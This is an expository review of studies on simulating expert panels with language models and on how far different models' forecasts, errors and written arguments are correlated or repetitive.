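In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) studied how much AI would help criminals attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to take part. For each of five levels of AI ability, the experts estimated quantities such as the number of criminal groups, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds and the size of the ransom. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them.

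Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions in the roles of five simulated experts. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), explains that an earlier Claude model wrote the profiles, giving each expert a background, a speciality and a characteristic approach. For example, one is an attack simulator who cares about stealth and what works in practice. The team set the temperature to 1.0 to encourage variety and averaged the five answers to each question.

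The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply when the risk model combines all the factors, so the two panels' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The close agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because probabilities can't exceed 100% and so leave less room for disagreement.

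The personas' estimates also varied less, relative to their size, than those of the human experts. Murray and colleagues suggest that the personas may really have agreed, or may have been too similar to elicit different opinions. A second round of estimates did not noticeably improve the results, so the team dropped it. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the human experts' estimates of total risk developed longer tails, reflecting a growing chance of very large losses, but the simulated estimates showed no such trend.

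Malcolm Murray, the lead author, and his colleagues describe the simulated estimates as conservative and warn that they may understate the total risk. In earlier experiments, they had noticed that models tend to resemble the more cautious human experts. In the companion paper, they trace the gap to different reasoning about Cybench, the set of hacking-contest puzzles behind many of the questions. The model's reasoning expressed more doubt that an AI able to solve all the puzzles would be much use in a real crime, which is a reasonable doubt. The simulated estimates are "conservative" only in the sense that they were lower than those of the nine people on the human panel, and nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth.

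### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, revisited the same human estimates with newer methods and other models. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts independently give estimates and reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. A three-round study usually takes three to four months.

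Lorenz and Fritz replaced everyone involved with a language model:

1. Five personas receive the same question and evidence, and each returns an estimate, a plausible range and a rationale.
2. A mediator, also a language model, summarises the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement and disagreement. It does not say which persona gave which answer or recommend a value.
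3. Each persona reads the summary and confirms or revises its estimate.
4. The panel's final estimate is the mean or the median of the revised answers, depending on the task.

Lorenz and Fritz ran their panels mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, each in its own panel. Because nobody can check the probability of a hypothetical attack, they first tested the panels on similar estimates that they could check. Three published benchmarks record how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one success rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest.

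In Lorenz and Fritz's tests, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 estimated AI agents' benchmark results with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the mean of the other agents would have missed by 12 to 20 points. Two of the three open-weight models tested did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates became much less accurate, and on two benchmarks they were negatively correlated with the true results. The models evidently relied on prior information about particular AI systems.

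These results show good accuracy but provide little information about diversity. The panels answered in a single round, so the test leaves out the mediation and scores only their average. The personas' stated ranges contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so individual personas were often overconfident.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the first, two separate panels of experts estimated how likely criminals are to develop malware successfully with help from AI systems of different abilities. The two human panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's simulated panel differed from the first human panel by only 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. Both simulated panels gave much higher answers than the humans on one question (51% to 61%, against 30% to 39%). That question used a puzzle that had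 taken contestants a long time to solve, although the human experts considered it easier than the time suggested. Lorenz and Fritz think this may explain the gap, which would mean that two models from different companies both relied too heavily on the solving time.

In the second study, climate scientists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 with strong warming, both models estimated a rise of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's estimate was still about half the human figure, while Opus 4.1's was close to it, and the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. The scientists' results were published in 2019, so they could have been in both models' training data.

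In the third study, on ransomware, the panels again agreed fairly well on probabilities and less well on counts. The worksheet assumed a baseline of ten criminal groups without AI. With the most capable AI, the final median estimates were 27 groups from GPT-5.1, 30 from the human experts and 175 from Opus 4.1. The caution that Murray and colleagues saw in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore not a general property of language models, or even of Anthropic's models.

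### Personas, models and mediation

Lorenz and Fritz also used the ransomware questions to compare how much forecasts varied by persona and by model. In the first round, forecasts from different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while those from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points.

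Changing the model produced twice as much variety as changing the persona, even before the personas saw one another's answers. Some of the 2.4 points may be randomness, since two runs of the same persona would also differ. In a separate test on the malware study, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas. The panel's estimates moved by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, far less than the gap between the two human panels.

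Mediation removed about four fifths of the difference between personas. Differences between models barely shrank, but each panel ran on a single model, and its mediator summarised only that panel. GPT-5.1 never received Opus 4.1's estimates, so there was no reason to expect the two to converge. A mixed panel might well have lost much of its variety too, so these results don't show that differences between models are more robust.

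The human experts also moved closer together after their discussion, but kept more of their differences. On Lorenz and Fritz's measure, the spread within the human panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55 (a quarter), while Opus 4.1's fell from 0.49 to 0.19 (about 60%). GPT-5.1 started with little spread and went from 0.10 to 0.08. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, instead of by the final spread.

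They also studied the reasons. Another model, GPT-5.5, sorted 1,862 rationales from the human and simulated panels by whether they contained each of eleven kinds of reasoning. All three panels drew on similar considerations, but at different rates:

| Rationale | Humans | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a technical limit on attackers | 25% | 80% | 62% |
| Expresses real uncertainty | 66% | 95% | 31% |
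| Mentions the panel's average or feedback | 1% | 46% | 50% |
| Mentions the expert's own role | 0% | 19% | 10% |

Part of the difference is due to length. The average human rationale had 234 characters, Opus 4.1's had 414 and GPT-5.1's had 736, so the models had room to mention more. The human experts moved towards the group average without saying so, while the models often cited that average. References to the expert's role are probably just an effect of the persona prompt.

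Once Lorenz and Fritz accounted for which panel was answering which question, all eleven kinds of reasoning together explained only another 1.8% of the variation in the estimates. For example, the GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 panels differed more than sixfold in their estimates of the number of criminal groups (27 and 175), even though every final rationale in both panels named limits such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

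### The ransom question

One question in the ransomware study produced the opposite problem, where the simulated experts agreed on a number for a reason few of them wrote down. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The simulated experts then had to estimate the average ransom across successful attacks, given AI of a certain ability.

The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five personas in each simulated panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The question can literally be read that way, and Lorenz and Fritz blame the ambiguous worksheet. But the human experts were estimating a different quantity, and eight of the ten simulated experts chose the same literal reading, on models from two companies. For the least capable AI, the median was $180,000 for GPT-5.1 and $175,000 for Opus 4.1, against $550,000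 for the humans. Pooling the ten simulated answers also gives a median of $180,000, so it would not have helped.

The same persona, a specialist in defending networks, was the only dissenter in both panels. This could mean that the persona influenced the answers, but if each panel has one dissenter, there is a one in five chance that both would be the same persona.

The mediation then made one panel worse. Opus 4.1's dissenter had answered $575,000. The summary reported a mean of $254,000 and mentioned that one expert's estimate was notably higher. Because its estimate was an outlier, the dissenter cut it to $275,000. GPT-5.1's dissenter received similar feedback but kept its answer, explaining that the others had probably mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

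The written rationales in Opus 4.1's panel referred vaguely to modest increases and never mentioned the multiplication. It appeared only in the model's reasoning trace, the working it produces before its answer, so the classification of rationales missed it. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to make clear it concerned victims who pay, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000.

Multiplying by 30% makes an estimate 70% too low, which is also the largest shortfall Murray and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this scenario. This may be a coincidence, and they do not say which quantity had the largest gap, but it is worth checking whether the same reading caused some of that model's apparent caution.

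### Economists and philosophers

Researchers have also tried to simulate expert judgements other than forecasts. The Clark Center regularly asks leading academic economists whether they agree with statements about economic policy. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, put 885 of these statements to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

The economists chose "Strongly Agree" 13.1% of the time and the models 0.1%. Unlike the models, the economists could decline to answer. Among those who gave an opinion, about 16% strongly agreed, which makes the gap slightly larger. The models chose "Agree" much more often than the economists did.

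Each model's answer matched the economists' most common answer on 45% to 65% of the statements. That may seem low, but the individual economists matched it only 52% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did better than that. The models resemble the centre of the profession more closely than its own members do. They were further from the most common answer on statements that divided the economists, which is where an adviser would most want to hear the range of views. (Part of this is inevitable, since the most common answer is harder to identify when a panel is split.)

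The results are limited as evidence about diversity because each model received one prompt, with no personas, at a temperature of zero, and so had no opportunity to give a range of answers. Gürdal and Torul also compared the models' short explanations with sample arguments for each position, and found that many explanations resembled the arguments for strong agreement. The models may therefore be less likely to pick the extreme label than to give an extreme argument. But one of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the sample arguments, so the comparison could be detecting that model's style.

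In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt used seven language models to simulate the views of 277 professional philosophers from their online profiles. The simulated philosophers disagreed systematically less than the real ones. According to a later paper, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), the simulated answers were also too strongly correlated across questions, and the extra training Shi and Haupt tried as a remedy helped only partly.

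*Can Machines Philosophize?*, a 2025 study, provides contrary evidence. It simulated populations of physicists and philosophers of science from little more than their field and career stage. The distribution of simulated answers differed from the human one by only 8% to 9% on average.

The two results could both be right, because a simulation can match the split on each question without matching how individuals' answers combine. Suppose half of 100 philosophers say yes to one question, half say yes to another, and the two answers are unrelated. About 25 will say yes to both, 25 no to both, and 50 yes to only one. A simulation in which the same 50 people say yes to both questions and the other 50 say no to both matches the split on each question, but it contains only two of the four possible combinations of answers. Checking one question at a time would not reveal the missing combinations.

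Researchers noticed too little variety in simulated surveys of the general public before they began simulating experts. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found that the average answers could look right while the variance was too small. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports the same problem for the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was smaller than that of the real answers on every question, and averaged 23% to 24% of it. On eight questions, seven of them about ethics, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. The ECB personas' forecasts of current-year inflation had 18% of the human standard deviation, so simulated experts seem to have much the same problem as simulated members of the public.

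### Human spread as a benchmark

The spread of forecasts in a human panel is a sensible benchmark for the spread in a simulated one, though it is not necessarily the right spread. If professionals with much the same information differ by several tenths of a point and 2,368 personas hardly differ, the personas do not represent the range of professional opinion.

Some of the spread in human panels comes from mistakes. In the ransomware study, one of the nine experts estimated a quantity with AI's help at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. A simulated panel without such answers would have a smaller spread, but that would not make it worse. Small human panels also differ a good deal from one another. The two malware panels were 16.6 points apart, so a simulation can match one group of experts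 and miss another.

The spread of human forecasts can also be too small to warn of large errors. The ECB's forecasters missed next year's inflation by 1.00 percentage point on average in the rounds up to 2023, but the standard deviation of their forecasts was typically only 0.243. Those years include the 2021 and 2022 surge in prices, which few people predicted. The simulated panel missed by 0.95 points with a standard deviation of 0.041, so disagreement among its personas gave almost no warning of the error.

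Matching the human spread is also a poor goal in itself. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.16 points to each persona's forecast of current-year inflation would reproduce the human spread almost exactly, but it would not improve the average forecast.

For questions with known answers, a better test is whether the simulated panelists make different mistakes. For questions that never resolve, human experts are still useful because they may understand a question differently. The ransom problem was discovered because nine people had answered the same worksheet. Without them, Lorenz and Fritz would have had only two simulated panels, using models from different companies, with medians just $5,000 apart.

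## Track records on resolved questions

When a question resolves, researchers can check directly whether several models made the same mistake. They can't check whether the simulated ransomware panels agreed on a wrong number, because nobody will ever observe the right one.

### Three models on 568 Metaculus questions

Spiro collected 568 yes/no questions that had resolved on Metaculus between January 2019 and December 2025, each with at least 20 human forecasters. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered them in 2025, using only the question and its background text. The prompt called for a probability with no explanation, and the temperature was 0.1, so a repeated question would get nearly the same answer.

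| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, 414 questions without likely leaks | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |
| Average lean towards "yes" | 12 points | 7 points | 14 points | – |

The models' errors (forecast minus outcome) were correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Even Claude's Brier score was almost twice the community's. That gap is out of date, since the Forecasting Research Institute now puts the best AI systems about level with superforecasters.

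The lean towards "yes" is a separate finding, because a correlation doesn't reflect each model's average error. The lean may come partly from hedging, because a forecaster who always answers 50% leans towards "yes" by 12 points on a set where 38% of questions resolve yes.

Many of the questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the models may have remembered some answers. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right with more than 95% confidence. Removing the 154 flagged questions, 27% of the total, raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.78.

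The check does little to rule out leaked answers, because removing the flagged questions would hardly change the correlation whether or not the answers had leaked. All three errors are close to zero on those questions, so they sit near the middle of a scatter plot, and removing points from the middle raises the variances and the covariance by about the same factor. The rule also misses any question whose answer only one model had memorized, and it discards easy questions that the models could answer without memorization.

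Douven instead used dates to identify clean questions. The study gave 15 models questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and counted a question as clean only if it resolved after every model's training cutoff. On the original set of 208 questions, the averaged forecast of five small models scored 36% worse than that of ten large commercial models. On the clean questions, it scored only 9% worse, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. Leaks can therefore badly distort a comparison of accuracy, and they probably affect Spiro's Brier scores more than the correlation.

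### How much of the 0.77 is shared error?

The earlier rough correction for luck in the shared outcomes reduced Spiro's 0.77 to a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' own mistakes. It treated the community's whole Brier score of 0.084 as luck. The community must have made some mistakes too, so luck probably accounts for less of that score, and the correlation between the models' mistakes is probably higher. If luck accounted for only 0.05, the correlation would be 0.67. The correlation is therefore probably between 0.5 and 0.77, provided that the models did not know many of the answers.

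Spiro says the models' errors are three to five times as correlated as those of people in a crowd. The correlation for people, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, not from the Metaculus forecasters' answers to the same 568 questions.

People probably would not have scored so low on these questions. Suppose two human forecasters have no bias and make independent mistakes, and luck accounts for 0.084 of each one's Brier score. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.3 only if each had a Brier score of 0.28, which is worse than answering 50% every time. If luck accounts for 0.05, the required score is 0.17, which is plausible for an individual, but a correlation of 0.1 would still require a score of 0.50. The models seem to share mistakes, but the claim that they share several times as many as people do has no support until someone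 runs the same calculation on individual human forecasts.

### Did the models' bias reach human forecasters?

Spiro then looked for signs that people had started to copy the models, using 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before 1 November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023 to see whether the community had moved towards the models' answer.

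The community's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.007). But the models' answers tended to be on the same side as the eventual outcome, and a crowd that follows the news will move that way anyway. After allowing for the outcome, Spiro estimated that the community moved 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points that separated them, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7, p = 0.36).

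This is weak evidence that there was no effect. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, and Spiro puts it at 23% for an effect as large as the one estimated. The effect would have had to be almost three times as large for an 80% chance of detection. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect the estimated effect, but this looks like too few. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so by the study's own figures, 500 questions would give a power of about 46%, and reaching 80% would take about 1,300.

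The timing is also a problem because in February 2023 people could consult an early version of ChatGPT, but not GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in 2024. The test works only if the early ChatGPT leaned the same way as the later models. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and Spiro notes that they may be among the people least likely to defer to a chatbot.

In a third study, Spiro compared how far the models and the community leaned towards "yes" on each topic, in percentage points. The community's figures cover questions that resolved before and after November 2022.

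| Topic | Questions before / after | Models | Community before | Community after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | 7.4 | 6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | 12.1 | −1.6 | 16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | 24.9 | 25.0 | −8.1 |

The correlation between the human and model patterns across the five topics fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT to −0.28 afterwards. It should have risen if people had absorbed the models' biases. Spiro infers that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data.

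Five topics are too few to establish this idea, though it is plausible. Even the correlation of 0.87 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), and without technology, which had 16 questions, it would have been 0.55. The people and the models were also predicting many of the same events, so if several widely expected technologies happened to arrive late, both would appear to lean towards "yes". The later figures are even less reliable. With six health questions, luck alone would typically shift the average by about 12 points. By Spiro's own test, the change in the correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92).

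### Seven models at the World Cup

Researchers can avoid leaks altogether by recording forecasts before the event. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Four were American (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview), two were Chinese (Qwen 3.7 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and one was French (Mistral Large 2512). For each match, the models gave the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win after 90 minutes. They did so at three times before kick-off, with and without web search, and with two prompts, for a total of 8,736 forecasts.

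Schröder and colleagues add up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so their Brier score runs from 0 to 2. Assigning equal probabilities to every outcome gives a score of 0.667. A day before kick-off, the models scored between 0.506 and 0.546, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Their probabilities had an average pairwise correlation of 0.943. Averaging the seven forecasts improved on the typical model by only 0.0047.

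That gain equals the spread of the forecasts around their average, by the ambiguity decomposition. The models therefore typically gave each outcome a probability within about 4 percentage points of the panel's average.

The 0.943 is not directly comparable with Spiro's 0.77, because it is a correlation between forecasts, not errors, and it depends heavily on the fixture list. Any competent forecaster gives a strong favourite a high probability, so uneven fixtures raise the correlation. A correlation of 0.943 and a spread of 4 points together imply that the probabilities had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the teams had been more evenly matched and that standard deviation had been 8 points, the same small disagreements would have given a correlation of about 0.7.

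The models may have had few mistakes left for averaging to remove, so the small gain does not show that they share large mistakes either. Two hours before kick-off, with web search, the average model scored about 0.510 and Gemini scored 0.497, while the bookmakers' odds scored 0.498. If the bookmakers' odds were as good as a forecast can be, the average model's avoidable error was about 0.012, and a gain of 0.0047 would remove roughly two fifths of it. That is a respectable share for a panel with a correlation of 0.943, though 104 matches are far too few to measure such a small gap reliably.

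Web search may have made the forecasts more alike. References to betting markets or odds appeared 60 percentage points more often in the rationales of models with web search than in those of models without it. But searching improved the score by only 0.023, so most of the models' accuracy came from information they already had about the teams.

### When agreement is a sign of accuracy

A model that agrees with a good forecaster is often accurate itself. Jeddi and colleagues (2026), whose work Peng and colleagues summarise, report an accuracy–correlation effect, in which more accurate models also follow the average human forecast more closely.

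This effect follows from simple arithmetic, even if no model has seen the human forecasts. Suppose the true probabilities of a set of events have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the crowd typically misses them by 5. A model that typically misses by 20 points, with mistakes unrelated to the crowd's, will have a correlation of 0.82 with the crowd. If the model improves until it misses by only 10 points, the correlation rises to 0.94, only because the model's forecasts are now closer to the truth, as the crowd's already were.

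A model can be accurate and highly correlated with the crowd without having independent skill, either because it copies the crowd's forecasts or because it has learned the crowd's habits, including its mistakes. In both cases, a user who already has the crowd's forecast learns little from the model. A researcher can test for independent skill by checking whether the two forecasts together predict the outcome better than the crowd's forecast alone.

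The forecasting company Vaticinus Research (2026) ran a test of this kind on 25 rounds of ForecastBench from July 2024 to May 2026. General-purpose models added almost no information to the price in an active prediction market, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters added far more in the one round with human data. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and one round is thin evidence about human forecasters. Still, the result suggests that a model's agreement with the market is little reason to trust the market more.

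Disagreement may be more useful when market prices are near 50%. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten models with market prices and found that seven were more accurate than the price on such events. The models did much worse relative to the market when the price was close to 0% or 100%. This makes sense because those prices are usually right, which leaves little room to improve on them.

In *TimeSeek*, the correlation between each model's errors and the market's was only 0.19 to 0.41. This may not contradict Spiro's account of heavily shared errors, because *TimeSeek* compares models with a market instead of with one another, and it correlates absolute errors, which ignore whether a forecast was too high or too low. Douven correlates squared errors. The choice of error measure greatly affects the correlation. The table shows the correlations for two invented forecasters whose own mistakes are independent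 and have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| What the researcher correlates | All events have a 50% chance | All events have an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast minus outcome | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 0.85 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.90 |

A forecast of 50% has the same absolute error whether or not the event happens, so luck doesn't affect the error on an event with a 50% chance. But if two forecasters both give about 80% to an event with an 80% chance, they will both have a large error when it doesn't happen. The same two forecasters can therefore look almost identical or completely unrelated, depending on the measure and the questions, so *TimeSeek*'s 0.19 to 0.41 and Spiro's 0.77 are not directly comparable.

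Correlated errors matter most to people who don't know how good a model is. If the model has a long track record, a user can work out how much weight to give it and will benefit from any new information it provides. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies users who believe only that the model has some minimum level of skill. These users are sure to benefit if the model's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with their own. If the errors are positively correlated, users are sure to benefit only when their own forecasts are noisy enough, or the model's minimum skill is high enough, to offset the correlation. Human and model errors were positively correlated in the paper's forecasting and social science data.

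### Choosing the same wrong answer

Exam questions avoid the problem of luck, because the right answer is fixed. They also offer several ways to be wrong, so researchers can see whether two models choose the same wrong answer. (This is impossible with yes/no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same.)

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards. Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the Hugging Face leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

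Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts three quarters of all mistakes, two test-takers who answer independently will still choose the same wrong option on about 60% of the questions they both miss. Human students would probably choose the same tempting options too. The Helm result therefore shows that different models often make the same mistakes, but not that this pattern is unique to language models.

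Kim and colleagues also examined how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, the rate was about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies. The researchers' statistical model puts it at about 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 7 points, a shared underlying design added 8, and having both models one standard deviation more accurate added 5. A user who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore end up with models that make especially similar mistakes.

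Company names can also be a misleading guide to how much two models differ. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

In another test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, then subtracted a human rating from each model's rating to get its error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This measure has the same weakness as Spiro's, because any quirk in the human rating affects both models' errors.

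Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are independent, so a high rate of agreement does not show that they think alike. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), is

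(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own stated probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as these two, whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

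Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.28.

Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rises with ability, meaning that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure, which makes it more convincing. Both teams tested models that have since been superseded, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) still found correlated errors among models that grade work against a set of criteria, and the errors stayed correlated in each company's more powerful models. The study could not determine whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the criteria, or disagreement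 among the human graders.

CAPA does not correct for luck in forecasting. Two forecasters who both answer 80% for events with an 80% chance of happening would have a CAPA of 0.26, although neither has made a mistake.

CAPA also doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a two-option quiz are easy ones, which any model gets right 95% of the time, and half are hard ones, which any model gets right 55% of the time. Two models whose mistakes were otherwise independent would have a CAPA of 0.21, because both would make most of their mistakes on the hard half.

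Zinner (2026) argues in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* that question difficulty explains most of the agreement between models. Across 395 models and 27,842 benchmark questions, median agreement, measured by CAPA, was 0.50. After Zinner used a statistical model to account for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, the median remaining correlation was −0.02. A separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions found a small remaining dependence (0.07) between models from different families.

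This weakens the case that models share peculiar flaws, but a serious limitation is that Zinner estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same false belief, the question looks hard, and the adjustment removes the error a researcher would want to find. Estimating difficulty from human exam results would be a better test, because it could identify questions that people find easy and models get wrong. Whether the cause is a shared flaw or a hard question matters less to someone who just takes a vote among models, because the majority gets the question wrong either way.

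## Studies of repeated arguments and stock answers

Forecasters' written reasons are harder to compare than wrong answers on a multiple-choice test, because the same argument can be worded in many ways. Researchers who study repetition in free text must first decide when two passages make the same point, and their results depend heavily on that decision.

### When do two texts make the same point?

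Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that a planned tidal power station in the fictional bay of Skarvik will supply electricity by the end of 2030. Each writes three sentences.

| Argument | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Of nine earlier tidal stations, two opened on time. | Schemes like this one usually overrun. |
| Status quo | Nobody has started building. | Construction has yet to begin. |
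| Regulatory delay | The environmental permit will take three years. | Officials have barely asked what the turbines would do to fish, and they are slow. |

A person reading the two rationales would see the same three arguments in both, but a program that searched for repeated phrases would find nothing because they have no sentence in common.

Researchers can therefore measure repetition by coding the rationales, which means having a person or another language model mark the arguments each one contains. Both Skarvik rationales would get the same three marks. The result depends on the categories, since a label as broad as "regulatory delay" would also cover a dispute over fishing rights or a slow connection to the power grid.

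A second method splits each text into single claims, groups the claims that mean the same thing, and counts the groups. A simple count would treat a claim that appears once like one that appears a thousand times, so some researchers use an effective number of claims:

exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each group's share of all statements. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. The six statements about Skarvik form three groups of two, so their effective number is 3.

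A strict computer program would give a higher figure. A common rule puts two claims in the same group only if each implies the other. "Two of nine opened on time" implies that such schemes usually overrun, but not the reverse, and the two statements about the permit also differ in detail. Only the status quo statements would match. That leaves five different claims, one of which appears twice, so the effective number is 4.8.

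The cheapest method uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

u · v / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts are unrelated. This method works on millions of pairs, but the value depends on topic, format and tone as well as argument. A third forecaster might expect Skarvik to open early because the government has already bought the turbines. That rationale would still score fairly high against the other two, because all three are short forecasts about the same power station.

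Another option is to ask for answers that are easy to match. In *Are all LLMs the same?* (2025), Kayser-Bril asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for lists of 200 dates in world history, and compared the dates instead of the descriptions. Across about 300 lists, two by ChatGPT shared an average of 18 events per 100, while one by ChatGPT and one by Gemini shared 14, only about a fifth fewer.

### *Artificial Hivemind*

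In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to measure repetition in more than 70 language models, and described 25 in detail. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. One was for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. In another, which the American broadcaster KQED quotes, a graduate student wanted ideas for a thesis on the Marxist thinker Gorz. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0.

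In 79% of cases, the average similarity between pairs of one model's fifty answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the two models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from companies on different continents, averaged 0.81. Both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching" to advertise a range of iPhone cases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same motto, although that is less surprising in models from one company.

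Jiang and colleagues conclude that a group of models may not provide real diversity. That would be a problem for anyone building a panel, but their conclusion depends on what a similarity of 0.8 means. They report that answers to different requests typically score between 0.1 and 0.2, and note that this only gives a sense of the scale. Answers about iPhone cases and Marxist theory, for example, would be very different whoever wrote them.

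In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues looked for a better comparison. Among answers from 43 of the original models, they found pairs that gave different ideas in response to the same request. They identified the ideas both by grouping the answers' embeddings and by having Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read the texts.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
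|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | under 0.1% |
| Same request, different ideas (Claude's reading) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped embeddings) | 0.72 | 32% |

An average similarity of 0.71 between two models is therefore about what one would expect if they never produced the same idea, and does not mean 71% agreement.

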